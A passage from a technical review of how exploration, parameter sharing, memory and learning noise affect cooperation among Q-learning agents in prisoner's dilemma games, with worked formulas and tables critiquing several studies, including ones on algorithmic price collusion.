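| Nothing | Declined steadily as exploration rose |
| Temperature | Improved modestly at low and intermediate exploration, but fell below the original version at high exploration |
| Training progress | Improved strongly in a narrow intermediate range, then fell sharply |
| Both | Stayed stable and rose slightly as exploration increased |

Weng and Lee call this causal evidence that missing information contributes to the collapse. The intervention did change the outcome, but the pattern does not fit a simple lack of information. The temperature fell in a straight line throughout training, so within one run it already indicates how much time has passed, and a coarse measure of progress gives the agent no new information. If only information mattered, the temperature alone should have worked as well as both signals together.

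The difference must therefore come from how the network used the inputs. For example, two inputs that change together may affect the speed of learning or make it easier for the network to adjust its values as training proceeds. They could not have helped it distinguish early experiences from late ones within a training sample, because the buffer never held both. Adding two uninformative inputs instead, such as constants or random numbers, would show how much of the improvement comes from the larger input alone.

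The result with both signals also weakens the case that sharing causes the collapse. All 900 agents still trained one network, yet cooperation no longer declined as exploration rose, so sharing cannot be sufficient for the collapse. Weng and Lee nevertheless write in their discussion that collapse persists at high exploration despite these measures, and that no amount of added state information can overcome the limit. Their description of the version with both signals contradicts this for the range they tested.

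### Clusters in the hidden layer

Weng and Lee looked for signs of the failure inside the network. The network represents each state as 96 numbers, one from each hidden unit, and combines them into the two action values. Weng and Lee projected these representations onto a plane and coloured each point by the action the agent took. Cooperative and defective actions occupied partly distinct regions when exploration was weak. With strong exploration, the points were more diffuse and the cooperative regions were smaller.

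To measure this structure, they used an algorithm to sort the representations into two clusters and then calculated a silhouette score. For each point, the score compares a, its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the points in the other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, and one equally far from both clusters scores 0. The average score rose at intermediate exploration and fell when exploration was strong, while cooperation declined throughout. Weng and Lee attribute the temporary rise to convergence on defection, with most states producing similar representations. They also caution that the score measures how clearly the points cluster, not whether the clusters separate cooperation from defection, because the algorithm had no information about which action each agent took.

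These measurements add little to the evidence from the action values. A trained network with fixed weights always represents a given state the same way, so 32 states give at most 32 distinct points. If agents sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect in the same state, both actions fall on the same point. The Boltzmann rule makes this common when the two action values are close. A small value gap and random choice therefore produce some overlap between the colours, without any separate failure in how the network represents states.

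The silhouette score also depends on how often each state occurs. If every agent cooperates 10% of the time, independently of the others, an agent and its four neighbours all defect in 59% of steps. If every agent chooses at random, each of the 32 states occurs in about 3% of steps. The average score can differ between these populations even if the network represents every state identically in both.

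### Learning to defect or becoming indifferent

The most direct evidence comes from the action values. At D_r = 0.25, Weng and Lee switched learning off and then measured the average gap between the values of cooperating and defecting. The gap shrank steadily as exploration rose and approached zero at the highest levels. The average size of the values stayed within a limited range, so Weng and Lee rule out numerical instability in which a network's estimates grow without limit.

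The recorded gap is an absolute value, so it does not show which action the agents preferred. A gap of 0.1 counts as 0.1 whether it favours cooperation or defection. The table gives the rates of cooperation that these gaps produce at the evaluation temperature of 0.10.

| Size of the gap | Cooperation if agents favour defection | Cooperation if agents favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
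| 0.05 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 88% |

A shrinking gap moves cooperation towards 50% from either side, so it can explain a decline from 88% to around 50%, but not a decline to 12%. The average gap also sets a lower limit on cooperation. If the average is 0.05 across all decisions, agents cooperate at least 38% of the time, however the gaps vary between states. This is because each further increase in the gap affects the agents' random choices less, so a mix of large and small gaps produces more cooperation than a uniform gap with the same average.

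Weng and Lee describe the outcome both as indifference between the actions and as convergence on low cooperation. Exact indifference would produce 50% cooperation, so these are different results unless "low" means about half. The descriptions could both be right if the gap between the actions' values is tiny relative to values in the tens but large relative to the temperature of 0.10. For example, a gap of 0.2 is only 0.4% of a value of 50, but it reduces cooperation to 12%.

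Cooperation also fell to low values in the check with supposedly greedy agents. If agents choose greedily, even a tiny preference for defection is enough to produce this result. At the stated temperature of 1, however, agents would have to value defection about 1.4 more than cooperation to cooperate only 20% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a gap near zero between the two values. It is more likely that the agents did choose greedily and the stated temperature is an error. In that case, strong exploration left them with a small preference for defection in most of the situations they encountered.

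That would be a different failure from the one Weng and Lee emphasise. A network that can no longer distinguish two actions should err in both directions, but these agents would have erred mostly in one. One possible cause of this bias is that exploration makes partners respond less reliably to an agent's behaviour, which removes the future benefit of cooperating but leaves the immediate gain from defecting. Reporting the signed gap for each of the 32 states would help to decide between these explanations.

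### Populations in which every agent learns separately

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, studied 2,500 agents on a grid, each with its own Q-table and no shared network or replay buffer. The payoffs had the same form as Weng and Lee's, with D_g and D_r both equal to 0.1, the least harsh setting in Weng and Lee's range. Agents explored by the epsilon-greedy rule with a constant epsilon of only 0.01 and learned for two million rounds. Before each move, an agent observed how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, but not its own previous move.

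Cooperation was modest even under these favourable conditions. Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from one to 12 and found the most cooperation with three. Agents with three neighbours cooperated for about six rounds at a time and defected for about 15, which implies that they cooperated in a little under a third of rounds. With three or four neighbours, defection had a higher average action value than cooperation in every state, even when all neighbours had just cooperated.

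Agents that learn separately can therefore fail to reach high cooperation even when they barely explore and the payoffs are mild. Weng and Lee's shared network produced more cooperation at the same harshness when exploration was weak. This doesn't show that sharing helped, because Ku and colleagues also used a lower discount factor of 0.9, and cooperation in their model depended strongly on the discount factor. When it was 0.7 or below, cooperation was negligible for every number of neighbours. They also never varied epsilon, so their results don't show how steeply cooperation falls among separate learners as exploration rises.

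When agents learned separately, some valued cooperation more than defection even where the average gap favoured defection. A shared network rules this out because it gives all agents in the same state the same two values, one for cooperation and one for defection. Separate learners can therefore keep a minority of cooperators after the average has shifted towards defection.

Separate learning has a drawback when there are many states. With 12 neighbours, Ku and colleagues' agents had 13 states to learn about, and they met the more cooperative states so rarely that their value estimates for them remained unreliable. The agents seldom cooperated for more than one round in a row. A shared network would learn about such states from the whole population's experience. Guo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in *SocialJax*. Sharing a network makes training faster, but separate networks let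 agents keep individual policies instead of settling on a uniform convention.

Conflict within a shared network is more plausible when agents have different numbers of neighbours. Ku and colleagues also tested interaction networks in which a few agents, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. Agents with few neighbours cooperated relatively often, while hubs almost never did. If these agents shared one network that received no information about how many neighbours each had, it would have to use the same values for both kinds. On Weng and Lee's grid, every agent has four neighbours, so this conflict does not exist.

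The closest comparison using deep networks comes from Son and colleagues, who gave each agent its own network to train. The agents also discarded their experiences after each round of training, so they could not have learned from outdated data in a replay buffer. Most of the densely linked populations still ended in complete mutual defection, while sparser ones often did not. Cooperation can therefore fail without a shared network or a shared buffer, though the same learning algorithm does not always make it fail.

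In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let each agent choose any other as a partner, and each agent used additional networks to learn whom to select. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only the candidates' past actions, even though epsilon was still 0.05 and every agent still learned separately. Agents attracted partners if they had a record of cooperation, but not if they mainly exploited others. This experiment ran for twice as long as the one with random partners, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of choice.

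Son and colleagues also tested whether more information helps when agents choose their partners. When agents saw a partner's identity as well as its most recent action, mutual cooperation fell to less than 30% of interactions. They suggest that identity made learning easier for defectors, because a defector had to learn only to exploit the agent it had selected, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many agents. When agents saw a partner's identity and its last five or ten actions, more than half of interactions again ended in mutual cooperation.

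## How does exploration weaken reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma?

Agents that remember the last round can sustain cooperation through reciprocity. Each agent cooperates with partners who have just cooperated and defects against those who have just defected, so cooperating lowers an agent's reward now but raises it in the next round. Exploration weakens this link between cooperation and later reward, because a partner's random actions do not depend on what the agent did before.

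### What cooperation costs and what it brings

In the games that Weng and Lee used, D_g and D_r both equal D, so an agent that defects immediately gains exactly D, whatever its neighbours do. Cooperating is therefore better only if the neighbours' later responses make up for losing D.

A neighbour's cooperative response is also worth a constant amount, 1 + D. When the neighbour cooperates instead of defecting, the agent's payoff rises from −D to 1 if the agent cooperates, and from 0 to 1 + D if it defects.

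A simple model can combine the two amounts. It is an illustration and does not come from any published study. Suppose a neighbour responds to an agent's last action with weight w, which means that the neighbour's probability of cooperating is higher by w if the agent has just cooperated. A neighbour on a grid that copied one of its own four neighbours at random would have w = 1/4. If the neighbour also takes a random action with probability ε, its response shrinks to w(1 − ε). If only the next round counts, and γ is the discount factor, cooperation pays when

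γ × w × (1 − ε) × (1 + D) > D.

The following table uses γ = 0.99 and w = 1/4.

| D, the gain from defecting now | Next-round benefit of cooperating if ε = 0 | Largest ε at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | None |

Exploration and harsher payoffs (higher D) both reduce the margin by which cooperating beats defecting. Harsher payoffs raise the gain from defecting much faster than they raise the value of a response, so without exploration the margin shrinks from 0.17 at D = 0.10 to 0.02 at D = 0.30. Raising ε by 0.1 lowers the margin by about 0.03 at every level of D. That hardly matters at D = 0.10, but it makes defecting the better choice at D = 0.30.

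The numbers depend heavily on w. If neighbours responded twice as strongly, cooperation would be the better choice at D = 0.40 up to an ε of 0.42. The model also has a fixed w, although agents learn how to respond, and a population that drifts towards defection may stop responding to cooperation at all. Responses after the next round are left out, and they could add to the benefit of cooperating. Finally, ε is not equivalent to a temperature, because under Boltzmann exploration the amount of randomness changes with the action values.

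Another gap in the model is that its condition depends only on how much agents currently explore. Weng and Lee measured every population at the same low temperature, by which point the incentive to cooperate should have recovered. If cooperation stayed low, the agents' learned values must have continued to favour defection after exploration declined. This is possible because an agent has no reason to start cooperating while its partners defect regardless of what it does.

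### Strategies that use the last round

Two agents that remember both actions of the last round can face four situations, and a strategy assigns an action to each of them.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
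| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) lists only three equilibria for such learners when exploration is rare: both agents always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known reciprocal strategy, but two learners will not settle on it, because it is not the best response to itself. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating if the discount factor is high enough, and by always defecting otherwise.

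Grim trigger can be an equilibrium, but exploration quickly ends the cooperation it supports. After one exploratory defection, both agents defect until exploration makes them both cooperate in the same round. With ε = 0.1, each agent deviates from its strategy in 5% of rounds. Mutual cooperation therefore has a 9.75% chance of breaking down each round, and once it has broken down, a 0.25% chance of restarting. In the long run, both agents cooperate in 2.5% of rounds.

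Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers from such accidents. If one agent explores by defecting, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that. With the same ε of 0.1, both agents cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

The round of mutual defection also serves as a punishment. An agent that defects after mutual cooperation gains D at once, but earns 0 instead of 1 in the next round. The pair then cooperates again, so later payoffs are unchanged. Without exploration, cooperating is better if the discount factor γ is larger than D. All the payoffs that Weng and Lee tested easily meet this condition, since they used a γ of 0.99.

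### How much exploration win-stay, lose-shift can withstand

Barfuss and Meylahn derived the corresponding condition for two agents that never stop exploring. Each agent has its own table of values and learns only from its own rewards. The agents use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that takes an agent's own future exploration into account when it estimates later rewards. For D_g = D_r = D, the condition reduces to

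γ × (1 − ε)² > D.

Exploration weakens reciprocity in two ways. After mutual cooperation, an agent that cooperates again raises the probability that the two actions match by only 1 − ε, because exploration may lead its partner to defect. Matching actions lead both agents to favour cooperation in the next round, but exploration makes them follow that preference less reliably, which reduces the benefit by another factor of 1 − ε.

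With γ = 0.99, win-stay, lose-shift remains stable up to ε = 0.68 at D = 0.10, 0.50 at D = 0.25 and 0.36 at D = 0.40. Harsher payoffs therefore lower the limit on exploration among fully independent learners too. The limits are higher than in the illustration because a partner in a pair responds to only one agent, while a neighbour on the grid responds to four.

When D_g and D_r differ, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (1 − ε/2) × D_g + (ε/2) × D_r. This is the immediate gain from defecting against a partner who favours cooperation but sometimes defects. As in a single round, exploration raises this gain if D_r is larger than D_g and lowers it if D_r is smaller.

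Learners may not find a stable strategy or be able to keep to it. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, an ε of 0.3 led to low cooperation, even though the games included one with D = 0.25, where win-stay, lose-shift is stable up to an ε of 0.50. The gaps between the action values may explain this. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap in favour of the prescribed action is γ(1 − ε)² − D. When both agents always defect, the gap in favour of defection is D, however much they explore, because nothing an agent does changes how its partner will respond. The table gives both gaps for D = 0.25 and γ = 0.99.

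| ε | Gap that protects win-stay, lose-shift | Gap that protects always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | None, because the strategy is no longer stable | 0.25 |

If strategies with larger gaps last longer, as in Meylahn and Schäfer's model, cooperation has a clear advantage when exploration is rare. It loses that advantage at an ε of about 0.3, well below the value at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes unstable.

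Simulations in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) support this interaction over a much wider range of games. Schaefer tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, and ran 100 games for each. In every game, two separate Q-learners that remembered only the previous round played a million rounds with a constant ε between 0.01 and 0.1.

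To compare the games, Schaefer combined the payoffs and the discount factor into one ratio, which measures how strongly a model of an evolving population is drawn towards cooperation relative to defection. Cooperative strategies began to appear once this ratio reached a threshold proportional to the exploration rate, ε. Win-stay, lose-shift emerged at the threshold in almost all of the tested range.

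Schaefer estimated part of the threshold from the simulations rather than deriving it from a theory of Q-learning. The result also applies only to strategies that restore cooperation after mutual defection. When Schaefer counted grim trigger as cooperative, no similarly clear pattern appeared.

### A proof for two players with one table

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Both players use the same Q-table, an extreme form of parameter sharing, so every update changes both players' strategies. The proof depends on this sharing and does not cover independent learners.

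The main example has a cooperation incentive of 1.8, which gives the payoffs R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2. After rescaling, D is 0.125. With the discount factor of 0.6, endless mutual defection is worth 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 and endless mutual cooperation is worth 9. If the players never explore, learning has three phases:

1. Both players defect in every round, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. If the initial value of cooperating in that situation is above 5, the ranking eventually flips. The players now follow lose-shift.
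2. The players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. If the initial value of cooperating there is above 6.5, this ranking flips too, and the players reach win-stay, lose-shift.
3. Both players cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so approaches 9.

The players therefore need optimistic initial values. They will never try cooperating unless their initial estimate of its value is higher than the value they learn for defecting.

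A second theorem covers players that explore. It requires an ε small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to remain stable, and a small learning rate α. The largest permitted α is proportional to log(1/ε), so more exploration requires slower learning. α must also be smaller for the result to hold with greater certainty. Under these conditions, the players are very likely to reach a cooperative strategy in a number of steps proportional to 1/α.

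Both limits exist because exploratory actions update values that would otherwise stay fixed until a ranking flips. A few small updates do no harm, but many large ones can send the players back to always defecting. The theorem also counts lose-shift as cooperative, although players who follow it cooperate only every other round, so its guarantee is weaker than lasting mutual cooperation.

In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 steps for each combination of ε and α, no run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2. In this paper, ε is the probability of taking the lower-valued action, so 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 in the formulas above.

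*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* says the failure happened because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable. But by the inequality in the paper's appendix, the strategy remains stable for these payoffs until ε reaches about 0.255, so it was still stable at 0.2. The gaps between action values may again explain the failure. At ε = 0.2, the gap protecting win-stay, lose-shift is about 0.12, while the gap protecting always defecting is 0.20.

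The paper also tests a deep Q-network, which the proof does not cover. A network with 32 hidden units trained first against a random opponent and then against itself, with a discount factor of 0.8. Across five runs, it switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift at around iteration 6,000. A shared network can therefore learn reciprocity without starting from a cooperative strategy, at least with only two players.

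In that test, ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01 over 600 steps. If these steps are training iterations, the network trained for thousands of iterations with very little exploration before it reached win-stay, lose-shift. Weng and Lee's populations had no such period, because their temperature kept falling until learning stopped.

### Noise in actions and noise in learning

Exploration adds noise to an agent's actions. The agent's estimates are also noisy because it learns from limited samples. In a short series of rounds, a partner may happen to cooperate more or less often than its strategy implies, and the agent's estimates shift accordingly.

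Exploration changes the incentives by reducing what cooperation brings in return, even for an agent that knows its partner's strategy perfectly. Sampling noise leaves the incentives unchanged but makes the estimates fluctuate around their correct values. These fluctuations can temporarily reverse a ranking and so move a pair from one strategy to another.

Barfuss and Meylahn first removed sampling noise by calculating every update from exact averages over all possible actions. They started the agents from 250 random sets of values, with a discount factor of 0.99. At most 40% to 50% of these starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the exploration and learning rates were both below about 0.1. When either rate was higher, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

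They then restored the noise. The agents kept their strategies fixed for each batch of rounds, then updated their values from their experience in that batch. With ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.3 and batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80% of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the share without noise. This is the percentage of pairs that learned the strategy, so it is not directly comparable with the share of cooperative actions in Weng and Lee's experiment.

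Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that learning noise helps cooperation because win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable of the three equilibria. In their simulations, the shares of pairs that always defected or played grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Fluctuations seem to dislodge pairs more easily from the other two strategies, so pairs accumulate in win-stay, lose-shift. The gaps for D = 0.25 fit this account. At ε = 0.1, a fluctuation has to overcome a gap of 0.55 to end cooperation but only 0.25 to end defection. At ε = 0.3, the two gaps are almost equal, so learning noise would no longer favour cooperation.

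Geng and colleagues calculated that the size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves them. They also tested whether two separate Q-learners could escape from defection. The agents began with values that favoured defection in every situation, and ε fell from 1 to 0.01 during training. On average over 100 runs, the agents moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

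The payoffs in that test correspond to D = 0.25, the harshness at which Weng and Lee ran most of their checks. So agents that play completely at random at the start of training can still cooperate later, at least in a pair with a discount factor of 0.999. An agent in a pair also has only one partner to respond to, which makes reciprocity much easier than on a grid.

A high learning rate strengthens the fluctuations too, but it can also destroy cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two Q-learners with D = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. The agents sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift when they learned slowly and gave future rewards a high weight. Slow learners that gave future rewards a low weight still cooperated, but less often. When a high learning rate made agents rely mainly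 on recent experience, their partners' unpredictable behaviour destabilised cooperation, and defection took over.

Very low exploration slows learning, because agents rarely try the actions they currently value less. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, pairs with an ε of 0.03 learned win-stay, lose-shift more slowly than pairs with intermediate values. Even under good conditions, pairs needed around 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation when they learned in batches, and around a million when they updated after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that an influential early experiment by Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration for two learners to reach high cooperation.

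## How can learners without memory cooperate at all, and what ends it?

An agent that remembers the last round can make cooperation worthwhile by responding to what its partner did. An agent without memory cannot do this, because it has only one value for cooperating and one for defecting, whatever its partner has just done. Defecting gives a higher payoff in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, so accurate values would always favour it. If two agents without memory cooperate most of the time, both must wrongly value cooperating above defecting. Exploration can end their cooperation by correcting these values.

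### Cooperation when the values are correct

Goll and colleagues studied two independent Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration at a constant temperature, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both agents cooperate with probability x, defection earns 1 + x more per round on average. The future looks the same after either action, because neither agent remembers it, so the correct values differ by the same amount. The Boltzmann rule turns this gap into a probability of cooperating, and behaviour is steady only if that probability equals x:

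x = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + x)/τ))

At a temperature τ of 1, the solution is about 0.227. The gap is then 1.227, and 1/(1 + exp(1.227)) = 1/4.41, which is again about 0.227. This is the only fixed point of the learning process, the only set of values that the updates leave unchanged on average. Game theorists call it a logit quantal response equilibrium, in which both players choose the better action more often but not always, and each has correct expectations about the other.

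The fixed point moves with the temperature. Solving the equation for the three temperatures that Goll and colleagues analysed gives these rates.

| Temperature | Cooperation at the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 46% |

More exploration therefore raises cooperation here, but only because random choices pull it towards 50%, not because the agents come to value it.

Defecting is worth at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the equation implies that an agent with correct values cooperates at most 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. Two agents that cooperate in 90% of rounds for a long time must therefore have wrong value estimates.

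### Why an untested value can stay wrong

Q-learning updates only the value of the action an agent has just taken. Goll and colleagues built this into a model by averaging the update over everything that could happen in the next round:

average change in Q(a) = α × π(a) × [average reward for a + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, so the effective learning rate for that action is α × π(a). If the agent rarely takes an action, that action's value rarely changes.

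Suppose two agents cooperate in nearly every round, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. The value of cooperation settles at 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so defection is the better action. An agent can learn this only by defecting, and at a temperature of 1 it rarely defects if its current estimate of defection's value is low. The table shows how long the averaged equation takes to close the gap if the partner keeps cooperating.

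| Current value of defection | Gap in favour of cooperation | Chance of defecting in a round | Rounds until the values are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 1 in 56 | about 1,200 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | about 34,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 | about 1.3 million |

Each extra 4 points of error multiplies the waiting time by roughly 30 to 40. More exploration shortens the wait just as strongly. If the temperature is 2 instead of 1, an agent that starts with a gap of 12 will defect about once every 400 rounds, and the gap will close after about 7,000 rounds instead of 1.3 million.

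Epsilon-greedy exploration prevents such extreme delays. With two actions, the agent takes the less valued one with probability ε/2, however large the gap between their values. At ε = 0.1 that is once in 20 rounds on average, so the agent's estimate of that action's value lags but continues to be updated.

### Two million steps of apparent cooperation

In simulations by Goll and colleagues with these settings, the delay produced long phases that looked like stable cooperation. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time, and did so for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and after another long phase the agents began oscillating and never stopped.

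In the phase between cooperation and oscillation, one agent almost always defects. Its partner's correct values are then 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the partner cooperates about 27% of the time. Against such a partner, the defector's correct values are 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. With those values it would cooperate in about a fifth of rounds, but it rarely tries cooperating, so it takes a long time to learn that cooperating is worth 9.1. It keeps defecting in the meantime because of the same delay that earlier sustained cooperation.

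The oscillations begin when the defector's value for cooperation finally catches up:

1. The defector cooperates more often, which raises its partner's rewards.
2. The partner mostly defects, so its value for defection rises much faster than its value for cooperation, and it almost stops cooperating.
3. The first agent now earns less. Its value for defection drops quickly while its value for cooperation lags behind, so it cooperates even more.
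4. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

The discount factor determines whether the oscillations last. Goll and colleagues calculated that, at a temperature of 1, the agents spiral in towards the fixed point if the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that, the fixed point becomes unstable and a permanent cycle forms around it (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation). Even a tiny difference between the agents' starting policies then leads them into the cycle.

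The discount factor adds the same amount to the values of cooperation and defection, so it does not move the fixed point. But it magnifies the errors that a delay causes. If a partner's cooperation drops from 27% to zero, the correct value of defection falls from 10.4 to 5 when the discount factor is 0.8, but only from 2.1 to 1 when it is zero. The temperature is 1 in both cases, so the same delay distorts behaviour far more when the discount factor is 0.8.

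If both agents start with identical values, they cannot fall into the asymmetric cycle. In the deterministic model, two agents that both started at 0.9 cooperated for longer than the two million steps plotted and eventually reached the fixed point. Goll and colleagues put the time at four billion steps in their text and at 40 million in a figure caption. The caption is more plausible, because even if the value of defection had stayed at its starting point of −1.1 while the value of cooperation rose to 15, the update rule would close the gap in about 58 million steps.

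The starting values also matter. The agents had no long cooperative phases when they started with values around 25, the most that either action could be worth. Whichever action an agent took then lost value, so the agent soon tried the other one, and both values stayed up to date. Cooperation lasted only when the agents started with low values, because the action they took first gained value while the other's value stayed low.

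### Why earlier models missed this

Researchers had modelled Q-learning in such games for two decades without finding these phases. Their models resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average. According to Goll and colleagues, the 2003 derivation by Tuyls and colleagues relies on an unstated assumption that agents update the values of all actions at every step.

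That assumption removes π(a) from the averaged equation. The term for future rewards then raises both values equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them. That gap is enough to predict behaviour, and neither the discount factor nor the starting level of the values has any influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplified model reaches the fixed point of 0.227 within a few hundred steps, while the real algorithm may take millions of steps or never reach it.

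Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the discrepancy in 2010, but they changed the algorithm instead of the model. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning divides the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action, so rarely chosen actions get larger updates. The simplified model also fits agents that collect a large batch of rounds before each update, because a large batch contains both actions. Goll and colleagues describe these as useful variants that reduce the delay, but neither represents ordinary Q-learning. Some later papers use the simplified equations without mentioning the difference.

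### Cycles in which both learners make the same mistake

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, by Banchio and Mantegazza, describes a different way that learners come to cooperate by mistake. It analyses independent Q-learners with epsilon-greedy exploration. Each of two players has two dollars and can cooperate by investing them in a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Setting g = 1.8 gives the same payoffs as in the proof about two players with one Q-table: R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2. Here, however, each player has its own Q-table.

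In the simulations, the players went through irregular cycles:

1. Both cooperate. Occasional experiments with defection pay slightly more, and its value gradually overtakes that of cooperation.
2. One player starts to defect. The other now earns 1.8 instead of 3.6 for cooperating, so it soon defects too.
3. Both earn only 2, and the value of defection falls quickly. They rarely try cooperation, so its value remains close to what they earned when both cooperated.
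4. Cooperation looks better again, and both players return to it at almost the same time.

The players explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's reward depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Because the players rarely choose different actions for long, each mostly experiences cooperation when its partner cooperates too, and defection when its partner also defects. Cooperation therefore looks better than it is, because each player compares the 3.6 it gets from mutual cooperation with the 2 it gets from mutual defection. Defecting would actually earn it more whatever its partner did, 3.8 instead of 3.6 if the partner cooperated and 2 instead of 1.8 if the partner defected.

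Frequent exploration breaks this association. A player that often explores finds out what defection earns against a cooperator and what cooperation earns against a defector. It also updates its two values more evenly. At ε = 0.1, it updates the value of its preferred action 19 times as often as the other, but only twice as often at ε = 2/3.

Banchio and Mantegazza derive the exploration rate at which the cooperative state disappears:

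threshold = 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 the threshold exploration rate is 0.667, which the paper rounds to about 70%. Below it, the players end up either defecting or in the cooperative cycle, depending on their starting values. Above it, they always end up defecting. Two sentences in the paper state that cooperation needs exploration above the threshold, but the formal result contradicts them, as does the formula for the value of the cooperative state. That formula contains the square root of (g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2). At g = 1.8 the second bracket is 0.8 without exploration, reaches zero at ε = 0.667 and is −0.1 at ε = 1. A negative bracket has no real square root, so the cooperative state exists only at the lower rates.

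The paper also gives a formula for the share of time the players prefer cooperation. The table uses this formula at g = 1.8, for players whose starting values lead to the cooperative cycle whenever it exists, and adds the effect of random choices.

| ε | Time in which cooperation is the preferred action | Cooperative actions, including random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 83% |
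| 0.5 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 45% |

Up to ε = 0.5, cooperation declines mostly because of random choices, not because the players' preferences change. At the threshold, the players go from preferring cooperation half the time to never preferring it, as a steady state suddenly disappears. The same kind of loss occurs in coordination games. Beyond the threshold, cooperation rises again towards 50%, although the players now always prefer to defect.

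The threshold falls as the payoffs get harsher. In this game D_g and D_r are equal after rescaling, so a single number D measures harshness, and the threshold becomes 1 − √(D/(1 + D)). That is 70% at D = 0.10, 55% at 0.25 and 47% at 0.40. Harsher payoffs and more exploration therefore combine to make cooperation harder to sustain, even when no player can reciprocate.

These thresholds are far above the exploration rates of 10% or less that experimenters usually choose. The thresholds also depend on Banchio and Mantegazza's simplifying assumptions that both players start with the same values and that each learning step is so small that chance averages out. With different starting values the system is chaotic, though in their simulations the share of time spent cooperating stayed close to the value given by the formula.

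### Tests of the coupling explanation

If uneven updating causes the mistake, updating both values in every round should remove it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for a broad class of learning algorithms. When a player can work out what its other action would have earned against the same move by its partner, it updates both values at the same rate and learns to defect, whether or not it explores.

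Coupling also requires the players to change their actions together. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) tested this with two firms whose Q-learning algorithms set prices without any memory. Each algorithm updated at random times, and with probability q its rival updated at the same moment. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 if both firms charge the competitive price and 1 if both charge the monopoly price. They found hardly any collusion when the algorithms rarely updated together.

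Conjeaud and colleagues then restricted the firms to a high and a low price, which turns the market into a prisoner's dilemma. With ε = 0.2, the algorithms cycled between cooperation and defection over 100,000 simultaneous updates. When the researchers made the timing of the updates completely independent, the values declined steadily in the run they present, and both firms came to charge the low price most of the time. An algorithm that switched to the high price lost money because its rival had not yet had a chance to switch, so it went back to the low price.

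A rising measure of cooperation can mislead. In the pricing game with 20 prices, the collusion index first fell and then rose again as ε increased. Conjeaud and colleagues attribute the rise to random choices, which include more high prices than the algorithms would pick when not exploring.

### How experiments both start and shorten cooperation

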